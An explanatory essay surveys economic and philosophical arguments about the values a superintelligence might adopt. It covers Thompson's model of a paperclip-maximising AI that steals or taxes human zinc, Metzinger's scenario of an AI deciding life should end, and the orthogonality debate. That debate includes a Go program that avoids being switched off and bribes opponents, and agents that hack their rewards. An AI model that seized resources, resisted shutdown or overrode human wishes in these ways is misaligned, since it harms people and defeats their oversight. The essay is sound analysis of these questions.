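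*Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?*, a reply to Feng in Quillette by the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett and Sean Welsh, comes closer to predicting what a superintelligence would do. They argue that even the most intelligent AI possible should divide its tasks among copies of itself and let each copy specialise in local conditions. Any learning agent has to choose between using the best method it knows and trying others that might be better. A swarm of copies can do both at once, and all can learn from whichever copy does best. Bennett and Welsh make an exception where one failure could be catastrophic for everyone, such as access to a button that ends the world.

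This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to avoid making every decision centrally. It is a weaker reason to expect capitalism, because copies of the same AI could divide up the work without owning anything, as the departments of a company do. The competing innovation agencies in Cottrell and Cockshott's socialist plan are decentralised in the same way.

### Thompson's selfish superintelligence

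In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models a superintelligence that wants paperclips, needs zinc to make them and gives no weight to human welfare. Humans own the zinc, so the superintelligence can buy it or steal it.

In the simplest version, governments can still punish the machine, for instance by limiting its electricity. It buys the zinc if punishing a theft would be less bad for humans than tolerating it. If punishment would be worse for them, the machine can predict that they won't carry it out, so it steals the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the machine is too strong for anyone to punish.

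Competition could still restrain it. Suppose that several superintelligences each control a territory and that people can move between them. If one of them seizes all the local zinc, people take their work elsewhere and it collects much less in future. It could instead "skim", taking a smaller share each year so that people stay. Let *S* be what it gains by seizing everything, *T* what it gains each year by skimming, and *s* what it would collect each year after people had left. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Skimming is at least as good as seizing everything when:

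*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, the machine will skim whenever *δ* is at least 0.5, meaning that next year's zinc is worth at least half as much to it as this year's. This protection disappears if people can't move, if the machines collude, or if every rival would take just as much.

When a single superintelligence rules everywhere, people cannot leave, but they may produce little if they expect to lose it all. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with an "encompassing interest", or a stake in the whole economy, is worse off when the economy shrinks. The same inequality applies, with *s* now standing for what the machine can take from people who no longer have a reason to work hard. The machine taxes people if it is patient and takes everything if it is not. Thompson expects it to be patient because software with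 backups has no natural lifespan. It might even limit itself to a fixed tax schedule if people would then produce enough extra zinc to make up for it.

The last case is a machine that gets only one chance to take from humans and so has no stake in their future. Humans can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the machine wants more, it has to pay in advance for zinc that they haven't made yet. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's model of bandits in west central Africa before colonisation. The machine will pay only if the zinc, after the delay, is still worth more to it than leaving humans alone. If it values leaving them alone at 90, and the delay reduces the zinc's value from 100 to 80, it will leave them alone and they will stay poor.

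These last three cases depend on humans producing something that the machine can't get more efficiently without them. Thompson argues that even if a superintelligence could make zinc better than people can, it would have more valuable things to do, such as designing nanomachines. But people take up land and energy, and if simple robots could produce more zinc with the same resources, the machine would gain by replacing its taxpayers. A patient machine would be more willing to invest in the robots. Thompson also considers a machine that needs nothing from humans, and suggests that they could pay it to reduce side effects such as pollution, though it is unclear what they would pay it with.

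The machine in this model steals less than it could when it skims or taxes, but it never comes to believe in liberty. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery, because a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education as far as these raised output. The model gives libertarians some reason to hope that a superintelligence would leave people alive and productive, but no reason to expect it to agree with them.

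### Predictions that it would agree

Jacob C. Witmer makes an explicit libertarian forecast in a comment on a 2016 blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan. Witmer, who describes taxation as theft, lists what he considers the great lies of American society, including the claim that banning drugs does less harm than dangerous drug use. He writes that machines smarter than humans "will see through these lies right away".

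Witmer also thinks the machines might care, because he expects companies to give robots something like human emotions. Robots without them would be worse at business, he argues, and he thinks having them would make robots capable of empathy. As evidence that machines will see through the lies on his list, he writes "because I can understand them". But a socialist could accept the argument about emotions and empathy and write a different list of lies, starting with the claim that workers freely agree to their wages.

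Caplan is a libertarian too, but he makes no such prediction. He agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice", and finds it plausible that some will be dangerous, mainly because governments will make them that way on purpose. Mises Wire's *Does AI lead to Socialism?* also defends free markets without claiming that a superintelligence would favour them. It repeats Mises's objection to planning and predicts that new kinds of work will replace the jobs AI eliminates.

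On the socialist side, Feng proposes the slogan "Robots of the world, unite!" But his robots work for the state, and he never suggests that thinking harder would make them socialists. Some current AI agents have voiced Marxist views, though this alone doesn't show that intelligence led them to those views.

### Two proposals that need no agreement

Two proposals from 2026 recommend economic systems for a world with superintelligence without predicting what the superintelligence would believe.

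In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib recommend markets under democratic government, even for a civilisation spread across many planets. They accept that AI could combine information far better than a human planner, but doubt that it could replace markets in drawing the information out of people. Much of what workers and consumers know is tacit, meaning they can't easily put it into words, but they reveal it by choosing between products at different prices. Goldstein and Salib attribute to Hayek the stronger view that some of this information doesn't exist until people choose.

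Goldstein and Salib add that if markets worked perfectly, a planner couldn't make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The planner could still equal the market, though. They also acknowledge that real markets have failures, such as monopolies and pollution, so their case depends on democratic governments being able to correct those failures. Their proposal does not rely on the AIs becoming liberals. They expect AIs to take part in the economy and in politics, and they want new rules for problems such as AI voters that can easily reproduce.

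In *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, Guthmann (2026) would prefer people to stop before building a superintelligence. If they don't, Guthmann wants the state to take over all long-term capital just before one is built and then hand control to the AI, under a constitution that requires equal distribution. Guthmann, who does not identify as a socialist, compares the result to a zoo, where nobody gives the strongest gorilla extra bananas. The AI could still use markets if they helped.

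Guthmann largely concedes the efficiency argument for capitalism, but argues that everyone could live very well even if this system were only 1% as efficient as capitalism with a superintelligence. For example, if capitalism with a superintelligence produced a thousand times as much as today's economy, 1% of that would still be ten times today's output. Showing that markets are more productive therefore does not answer Guthmann, who cares more about preventing a few owners from controlling everything. The plan depends on the AI obeying its constitution, rather than discovering that socialism is right. One commenter said the plan sounded more like "enlightened despotism" than socialism, and objected to treating fair distribution as a problem that more information could solve.

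### Which obstacles intelligence would remove

Greater intelligence would help most with computation. Cottrell and Cockshott simplify the economy in their equations by assuming that doubling a factory's output requires doubling all its inputs. But a planner could work with good approximations, as companies already do, and a superintelligence would find better ones.

A superintelligence would also remove some of the problem of dispersed knowledge. Sensors could report the half-empty steamer and the idle machine without help from the shipper or the manager. What people want is harder to observe. Many people would say yes to a free concert ticket, but offering it for the price of two dinners shows who wants it more than the dinners. A superintelligence could predict many of these choices and test the rest by offering things at different prices. That would be a market in consumer goods, which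 both Mises and Lange thought a socialist economy could have, and it would not settle who should own the factories.

Whether planning has an incentive problem depends more on the AI systems' goals than on their intelligence. Mises argued that managers of state companies have little reason to improve them because they don't own a share. Cottrell and Cockshott think prestige and the risk of demotion would motivate managers enough, and remark that Mises and Hayek did their best work in defence of capitalism without the prospect of great wealth. If AI systems ran the factories and all shared the planner's goals, this dispute about human managers would hardly matter. But people might still hide how much they could produce, and perhaps nobody could stop the planner from acting like Thompson's paperclip maker.

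People's values would still conflict even with perfect information and obedient machines. Suppose a town can afford a hospital or a theatre, but not both. A superintelligence might predict exactly whose lives the hospital would save and how many people would enjoy the theatre, but it would still need a rule for weighing one against the other. A market gives more weight to people with more money, Guthmann's constitution aims at equal shares, and Cottrell and Cockshott would let voters decide how much labour goes to shared services and how much to personal consumption. People who agreed on who would gain and lose under each rule could still disagree about which rule is fair.

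## Forecasts of a utilitarian or anti-natalist superintelligence

Utilitarianism is the view that the best action produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Classical utilitarians measure well-being as happiness minus suffering. Negative utilitarians think reducing suffering matters most, or is all that matters. Anti-natalists think coming into existence is bad, so people should not have children. The arguments that a superintelligence would or could reach one of these views mostly concern what a very intelligent mind would understand, rather than what it would find useful.

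### A mind that feels everyone's pain

David Pearce argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) that what he calls a "full-spectrum superintelligence" would be benevolent. He concedes that intelligence and benevolence seem independent at first glance. A brilliant and callous mind is not obviously incoherent, and some sociopaths with high IQ scores know that their victims suffer but don't care.

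Pearce replies that sociopaths know this only from the outside. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Experiences are as much a part of the natural world as the mass of an electron, so a mind that cannot grasp them is not fully intelligent.
2. Agony is bad in itself, and anyone who feels it knows this. Pearce doubts that "I'm in agony, but the agony doesn't matter" even makes sense.
3. So a mind that thinks your agony doesn't matter has not fully grasped what you are feeling.
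4. A full-spectrum superintelligence would grasp every subject's experience from within, without favouring its own.
5. It would therefore act against suffering wherever it could.

For the last step, Pearce compares the superintelligence to a person with a hand in a fire, who pulls it out without first working out how a fact about pain could imply that they ought to. His model for the fourth step is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people who see someone get cut feel a sharp pain themselves. Pearce needs this step because, as he points out, everyone could seek their own happiness, as Genghis Khan did, without anyone seeking it for everyone.

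Commenting on a reprint of Pearce's argument, G Gordon Worley III objects that it assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by reusing the machinery with which it models itself. A machine might instead have a separate model of human pain that accurately predicts how people react, and feel nothing itself. A respondent accepts that such a machine could still take over the world, but denies that it would be a full-spectrum intelligence. This makes Pearce's conclusion easier to defend but less informative, because much of the benevolence comes from the definition. Pearce's criteria for full-spectrum superintelligence already include taking other minds' perspectives and telling what matters from what doesn't.

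A superintelligence that felt other people's pain might still not help them. Someone with mirror-touch synaesthesia can look away from a wound, and a superintelligence that disliked feeling others' pain could stop monitoring them. It would then no longer be full-spectrum in Pearce's sense, but it might not care about losing that status.

Pearce's views about consciousness narrow the forecast further. He thinks a brain needs quantum effects to bind many sensations into one mind, and that ordinary digital computers can never do this. He admits this is "not a mainstream view", and cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that such quantum states would break down in a brain within 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds. If Pearce is right, a digital AI would be a "zombie" with no feelings. It could convert all the matter it could reach into "utilitronium", which is matter arranged to produce as much bliss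 as possible, or into "dolorium", its opposite, without understanding the difference. Pearce's benevolent superintelligences are genetically enhanced descendants of humans. Unless he is wrong about what computers can feel, his argument gives no reason to expect kindness from a superintelligence that runs on digital computers.

### A machine that concludes life should end

Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that respects human interests and the values people originally gave it. People recognise that it is better than they are at moral reasoning as well as at science. The scenario then unfolds in steps:

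1. The machine studies human minds and discovers that evolution has built self-deception into them, so people overlook much of their own suffering and frustration.
2. Looking at the evidence impartially, it finds that living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experiences.
3. It finds that suffering is more than the reverse of joy, because suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. Many people half-recognise this when they feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a happy person happier.
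4. It concludes that human values, once made consistent, put minimising suffering above maximising happiness.
5. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future conscious beings on Earth, and decides to act benevolently.

Metzinger presents the anti-natalist superintelligence as a thought experiment, "not a prediction", and gives it no probability. He wants to show that a machine could become an anti-natalist out of altruism, even if its designers had given it good goals. He imagines a peaceful ending, since anti-natalists generally ask people to stop having children and don't call for killing anyone. He still expects that humans would declare war on the machine because of "existence bias", an evolved drive to go on living that he thinks most people could never overcome, however good the arguments.

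Pearce thinks the badness of suffering is an objective fact, but Metzinger holds that moral statements are neither true nor false. Metzinger's scenario doesn't depend on moral realism, because the machine in it only works out what people's own moral intuitions imply.

Metzinger's argument depends on the claim that life contains more bad than good. He grants that this may be false, or that people could make it false with meditation, new drugs or brain technology, perhaps with the superintelligence's help. He calls this happier outcome "Scenario 2". He doubts, however, that even a superintelligence could free wild animals from suffering.

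The idea of existence bias makes the claim hard to test, because the machine can treat people's reports that their lives are good as symptoms of the bias. A more optimistic author could write the opposite story, in which the machine discovers that evolution made animals dwell on dangers and losses because less wary animals were more likely to be eaten. The machine then concludes that people underrate their lives and should have more children. It is hard to say which story is more plausible without a way to measure the balance of good and bad experience.

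The last two steps are also hard to reconcile. If nobody suffers from not existing because nobody is there, then nobody benefits either, and it is odd to call non-existence someone's best interest. Metzinger could say instead that a world without suffering is better even though nobody benefits, but by the same reasoning a world without joy could be worse even though nobody is harmed. The machine would then have to rely on its earlier conclusion that suffering matters more than joy.

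### How the machine learned its ethics

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor argues that Metzinger leaves out the instructions that the result depends on. He suspects there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. Its creators would have to decide what they mean by "ethics", or which examples the machine should learn from and how it should interpret them.

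A machine could infer people's values from their choices, an approach economists call revealed preference. If a man said that nothing matters more than preventing suffering, but had two children and would have them again, the machine would conclude that he thinks life is worth creating. Gloor points out that a machine built this way could never find that humans are biased, because it treats whatever they choose as what they value.

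The machine could instead extrapolate his preferences by working out what he would want if he were better informed and more consistent. It would then have to decide whether to keep his principle and treat his wish for children as a bias, or keep the wish and weaken the principle. An instruction to make him consistent allows either choice, and more intelligence would only help the machine carry out its choice more thoroughly.

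Gloor writes that if the machine reached an anti-natalist conclusion and could not persuade people by honest argument, people would have to choose between trusting the way they set it up and trusting their own judgement that the outcome is unacceptable. Those who trusted their own judgement could say that the machine had never found out what humans value and had only followed its creators' assumptions about what humans ought to value.

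Gloor has some sympathy with Metzinger's premises, and sees many reasons to care more about reducing suffering than about creating happiness. But Gloor thinks that counting only experiences leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning. Gloor would prefer an AI that finds a compromise between different value systems, with little suffering and with safeguards against disaster. Such a compromise probably rules out universal anti-natalism, and it leaves room for people who accept some fear and aching muscles to go rock climbing.

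### Harsanyi's theorem

The best formal argument for utilitarianism doesn't rely on any claim about what suffering feels like. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with a story about sharing fruit. It has two main assumptions:

- What is good for each person, and what is good overall, both follow expected utility theory. This means that every outcome has a number, its utility, and that a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
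- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that overall value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. For two people, Ann and Bob:

*V* = *w<sub>A</sub>u<sub>A</sub>* + *w<sub>B</sub>u<sub>B</sub>*

Here *V* is the overall value, *u<sub>A</sub>* and *u<sub>B</sub>* are Ann's and Bob's utilities, and *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* are the weights.

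Suppose Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. An apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, meaning it is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. A strawberry has a utility of 0.8 for Bob. On the overall scale, bananas for both are worth 1 and coconuts for both 0. Suppose a banana for one and a coconut for the other is worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana.

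If Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, the overall value is 60% of 0.5, or 0.3, because her apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana. If Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry, the value is 80% of 0.5, or 0.4. Now compare two ways of tossing a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann: apple, Bob: strawberry | Ann: coconut, Bob: coconut |
| Second toss | Ann: apple, Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut, Bob: strawberry |

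Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and both give Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. They are equally good for each person, so they must be equally good overall. The second toss is worth 0.35, the average of 0.3 and 0.4, so the first must be worth 0.35 too. Since tails is worth nothing in the first toss, heads must be worth 0.7. This is the weighted sum of the two utilities, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8.

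The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ann's weight were 0.9 and Bob's 0.1, the apple and strawberry would be worth 0.62, while a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob would be worth 0.9. A machine with these weights would satisfy both assumptions and almost ignore Bob. To rule this out, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

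The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not measure well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the total is only about 3.2. The equal outcome therefore ranks higher under the theorem, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being is indifferent between the two.

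Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that utilitarians need a further premise. It would be enough to show that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, so that keeping what they have is exactly as good for them as a 50–50 gamble on doubling it or losing it all. Such neutrality is hard to believe in at first sight. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi differently, by starting with a utilitarian ranking of risk-free options and showing that anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted version of the same utilitarian sum.

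None of this compels an agent that doesn't want to rank outcomes impartially. A paperclip maximiser can follow expected utility theory perfectly while valuing outcomes only by their number of paperclips. It will choose an option that produces one more paperclip over an option that is better for both Ann and Bob. This violates Harsanyi's second assumption, but that assumption is about what is good overall, which the machine isn't trying to achieve. It could understand the whole proof and use it only to predict how utilitarians will behave. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* presents the theorem as a result about ethics, for people who already accept its assumptions.

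The theorem has more force for designers who want an AI to serve many people. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, some researchers use it to argue that such an AI should maximise a weighted sum of those people's utilities. But *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that fixed weights may not serve them best if they hold different beliefs. If Ann is sure it will rain tomorrow and Bob is sure it won't, both can expect to gain from a machine that gives more weight to whoever turns out to be right. The weights would then depend on how well people predict events, which is not how a utilitarian would set them.

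### Does reason require impartiality?

Peter Singer worried about a similar gap between accepting the rules of ethics and having a reason to follow them. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), he says he once followed his teacher R. M. Hare, who thought that words like "ought" commit a speaker to judgements that would still apply if people swapped places. Someone who wants to own slaves, for example, would have to accept being a slave in the reverse situation. But a person could refuse to use moral words and pursue their own interests, and Hare's theory gave no reason to call this irrational. Singer came to believe, without being certain, that reason requires impartiality, and that people can see this by careful reflection, much as they see mathematical truths.

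In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to settle a conflict that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not. Sidgwick thought it rational to maximise everyone's good, but just as rational to maximise only one's own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue from evolution that ancestors who favoured themselves and their relatives left more descendants, so favouring oneself and one's relatives would feel right today whether or not it was. Evolution doesn't explain equal concern for every stranger so easily, and they attribute that concern to reason.

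Roger Crisp (2025), in a reply with the same title, sets out their claim that rational beings should tend to converge on utilitarianism if it is true and reason alone can reveal it. A superintelligence with no evolved attachment to a family would seem well placed to do so.

In *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), Guy Kahane replies that the appeal to evolution also undermines utilitarianism. Utilitarians need to believe that pain is bad, and evolution easily explains this belief, since animals that avoid painful injuries leave more descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits family loyalty, it should discredit this belief too. Utilitarians would then have to promote everyone's good equally without knowing what is good for anyone. If they can defend the belief that pain is bad despite its origin, other people may be able to defend loyalty to their children in the same way.

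De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge that impartiality is "empty of content" without a theory of what is good for people. They answer that if evolution explained every such theory, none would have an advantage over the others, and one could still be true. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great and then learn that someone has brainwashed them all. He thinks they should then stop assuming that the leader is great instead of going back to arguing about why.

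Pearce's theory might help here, because he thinks people know pain is bad by feeling it, whatever evolution has led them to believe. Singer doesn't think feeling pain is enough. In the interview, he argues that a description of suffering doesn't imply that anyone ought to reduce it, and that people need a further, self-evident principle to reach that conclusion.

Crisp objects that egoists can also resist the argument from evolution. Arithmetic helped people survive, but that is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Sidgwick claims it is not self-evident that parents owe more to their own children than to others, but Crisp suspects that most rational people would disagree.

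But Crisp has moved some way towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer since 2012. He imagines two planets. On one, rational beings give up something valuable for no reason. On the other, they sacrifice their own good for others, and whose good it is makes no difference to them. The first group now seems to him more likely to be irrational. He still recommends suspending judgement, because equally able philosophers disagree. BioEdge quotes Singer as saying that such disagreement lowers his confidence somewhat, and that he doesn't know whether everyone will accept utilitarianism in 100 years.

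### Abolishing suffering or ending life

Pearce, Metzinger and Singer all take an impartial view of conscious experience and distrust convictions that evolution would have produced whether or not they were true. But Singer counts happiness as well as suffering, Metzinger's machine decides that life should end, and Pearce wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview with William Joy, Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian and proposes rewriting the genes of humans and other animals so that they feel only different degrees of bliss.

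Some invented numbers show how people can agree on all the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. The strict negative utilitarian in this table counts only suffering:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Classical utilitarian's score | Strict negative utilitarian's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave life as it is | 100 | 20 | 80 | −20 |
| Abolish suffering gradually | 100 | 5 | 95 | −5 |
| End life painlessly now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

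The classical utilitarian and the negative utilitarian would both rather use biotechnology to abolish suffering than leave life as it is. But the classical utilitarian considers ending life the worst option, while the negative utilitarian considers it the best because some suffering would continue until biotechnology had abolished it. Pearce expects that to take at least several centuries.

Pearce says that non-existence would have been better than life as evolution has made it, but he says he has no plan to end life. Several of his reasons are practical. He says the world has "no OFF switch". Anti-natalists cannot end humanity by refusing to have children, because people who do have children will replace them. And many people who would never accept extinction might support a project to remove suffering. A superintelligence could overcome the first two obstacles. Pearce himself says that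 if AI soon destroyed all life on Earth, as Yudkowsky expects, the result would fit traditional negative utilitarianism, though he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong.

A classical utilitarian superintelligence would not necessarily keep people alive either. Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism seems to require turning all accessible matter into utilitronium, which would replace every thinking being with something that produces bliss more efficiently. A negative utilitarian superintelligence would have no such duty once suffering was gone. Pearce therefore considers classical utilitarianism the greater danger to a civilisation that is already blissful, while negative utilitarianism could favour ending a world like the present one.

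## The argument that greater intelligence finds moral truth

Pearce and Singer each defend a particular moral view. A more general argument leaves open which view is correct and claims only that a superintelligence would find it and act on it. The argument has five steps:

| Step | What it requires | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are moral truths. | Moral realism | Anti-realists, such as Metzinger |
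| 2. Reasoning can reveal them. | The falsity of moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths | Sceptics, and realists who think good reasoning can also lead to false moral views |
| 3. A superintelligence would come to know them. | Intelligence that extends to moral questions | People who think a machine could outsmart humanity without it |
| 4. Knowing them would motivate it. | Motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it | Externalists, who think someone can sincerely judge an act right and feel no motivation |
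| 5. That motive would prevail over its other goals. | Moral motives that outweigh all others | Many internalists, who think other desires can win |

The argument needs a combination of views that Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. He says that if it holds, the universe is remarkably benign, because the laws of nature guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent being will work against what is objectively bad.

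Each individual view has considerable support among specialists. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% internalism and 45% externalism. If answers on the two issues were unrelated, about 27% would accept or lean towards both realism and internalism. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

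### Whether intelligence brings moral knowledge

One argument for the second and third steps compares morality to mathematics. People learn about prime numbers by reasoning, even though nobody can see or touch one, and a superintelligence would surely know more about them than any human. If there are moral truths of a similar kind, it would be odd for a machine to master mathematics and miss them.

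Mathematicians can often expose an error by deriving a contradiction from it, but some false moral views may not contain one. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. The man's preferences are consistent, and he has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar. A moral realist can think the man is making a terrible mistake and still doubt that he would discover it by getting better at logic. On this version of realism, a thinker needs sound moral starting points as well as intelligence to find moral truth, and a machine's starting points depend on how people built it.

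Müller and Cannon defend the third step by asking what an imaginary, vastly improved Go program could think about. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They don't expect it to realise that stabbing its opponent would hurt, which is a reason not to do it, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second. They compare the program to a soldier who only looks for good ways to follow orders. To become dangerous, it would have to think more like a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They doubt that a machine could think this broadly and never ask whether its own goal was worth pursuing.

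Häggström replies that a system can consider a thought without concluding that it is true. The Go program could consider whether it would be bad to kill everyone. But if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the correct answer is no, provided that the number of wins stays the same.

This reply assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the program's goal, which a moral realist denies. Häggström accepts that the word could have an independent meaning. If it referred to the balance of suffering over pleasure, for instance, the program could work out that killing everyone would be bad, but he asks why it would care. He can therefore grant much of Müller and Cannon's third step and still dispute whether knowing that an act is bad would motivate the program to avoid it.

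### Whether learning improves goals

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that learning tends to improve what people want. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks somebody usually has to make an effort to combine great intelligence with such goals. He calls this the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" because he thinks the link between intelligence and good goals can be weak, but the two aren't fully independent, or "orthogonal".

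His main evidence is that education has widened people's empathy and helped end slavery and emancipate women. He argues that anyone who sees knowledge as a means of moral improvement must reject the orthogonality thesis in practice.

Education may improve people only when they already care about others to some degree, so its effect on them doesn't show that greater intelligence leads to moral truth. Learning how slaves lived gives a reader with ordinary sympathy a reason to oppose slavery, but it wouldn't give a paperclip maximiser one. Knowledge may also account for only part of past moral progress. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, that liberal societies may have spread because they did better economically, and that mistreated groups won many of their rights by campaigning for themselves.

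Aaronson also treats the Second World War as a test of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because it attracted better thinkers, and that most academics who supported the Nazis were mediocre. But the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, and many of the scientists he lists on the Allied side were Jewish and didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler.

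Aaronson's remarks about how AI systems work are more persuasive. He points out that ChatGPT has no obvious single goal, since one could describe it as trying to be helpful or trying to predict the next piece of text. Later systems might also have several goals, or goals that change. Aaronson thinks that if one of these were the pursuit of wisdom, the machine would not kill people to make paperclips. He may well be right, but the interest in wisdom could then have come from the developers or the training data rather than from intelligence.

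In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He suggests that this capacity may develop together with the capacity to learn about the rest of the world. A child who finds out what makes her brother cry is learning both how minds work and how to avoid hurting them. If the two capacities are closely connected, it could be hard to remove ethical sensitivity from a very intelligent machine without damaging its other abilities. Part of Railton's evidence is that psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. He doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

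Dung replies that a machine could answer the question "What ought I to do?" better than anyone and still want only paperclips. This is a good reply if ethical sensitivity is just a kind of knowledge. But Railton's definition includes responding appropriately, and a machine might have to care about people to do that reliably. In that case, a capable learner would acquire some good goals as it learned. Dung says that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis has to show that a system needs particular final goals to learn certain skills. Railton's hypothesis could meet that requirement if it were true of machines, but evidence about psychopaths concerns human brains, and a machine may learn in other ways.

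### Why a machine might keep its goals

Dung agrees with Häggström that a superintelligence that knows what is right but wants something else would usually keep its final goal, because it would judge any change by that goal. In a shorter piece with the same title as his paper, Dung compares such a system to a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting this, his team would be less likely to win.

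People sometimes change even their deepest goals, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He first suggests that people's final goals may just be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a mother's love for her children is only a means to satisfying such drives.

He also suggests that current methods of building AI set a system's goals independently of its intelligence. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. Systems can become excellent at collecting almost any reward, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems go round in circles indefinitely because this earns more points than playing as intended, and they keep pursuing points as they get better at it.

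These systems have no understanding of ethics, however, so we can't infer from them what a machine that understood ethics perfectly would do. Dung leaves open whether a system trained on an arbitrary reward could learn all of a superintelligence's abilities. He also acknowledges that his reasoning may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

Häggström argues that if a machine switched from making paperclips to a worthier goal, then paperclips were never its final goal. As he points out, this assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal like making paperclips. Someone who accepts the five steps denies this, so the argument is partly circular.

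He also describes a middle position, based on a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. Suppose a machine's goal changes as the machine reflects. The machine can settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, and always settles on the one true morality if the Tall Order holds. In the middle position, there might be a few dozen goals it could settle on. A machine that began with some concern for people could then end up with a different final goal from one that began with paperclips. Intelligence would narrow the range of final goals without determining which one a machine reached, so designers would still have to give it a suitable starting goal.

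### The amoralist

Philosophers test the fourth step with an imaginary person called the amoralist, who understands morality well but is unmoved by it. An example would be a professor of ethics who writes an excellent article on why stealing is wrong and then steals a colleague's wallet without reluctance.

An externalist can say that someone knows stealing is wrong and doesn't care, so on this view the fourth step is false. An internalist has to deny that she sincerely judges stealing to be wrong. Singer's teacher R. M. Hare thought people could use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so by "wrong" she might mean only "what other people call wrong". Other internalists would say she hasn't fully mastered the concept of wrongness.

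Dung argues that internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that writes an even better article than the professor's, explaining why killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, so an internalist can only add that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

The professor already knows the consequences of theft and can follow every argument against it. A defender of the argument might reply that the internalist's amoralist must still lack some knowledge that a superintelligence would have. But if she lacks only the motive that would make her judgement sincere, more intelligence may not help her. If an internalist defines knowing the moral truth to include caring about it, the fourth step becomes true by definition, but the third becomes much harder to defend. Pearce's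 definition of full-spectrum superintelligence had a similar effect.

Dung's reply is less effective against followers of Immanuel Kant. As Müller and Cannon explain, Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral insight and better motivation to act on it, while David Hume thought that beliefs motivate people only when combined with a desire. For a Kantian, reasoning can create a new motive, so the professor has reasoned badly somewhere. Redescribing her judgement doesn't refute that view. But a Kantian still has to identify her mistake, and it must be one that a purely instrumental reasoner would also have reason to correct.

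Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal. If "practically rational" means responding properly to moral reasons, then anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would be practically rational is assuming what the argument is supposed to prove.

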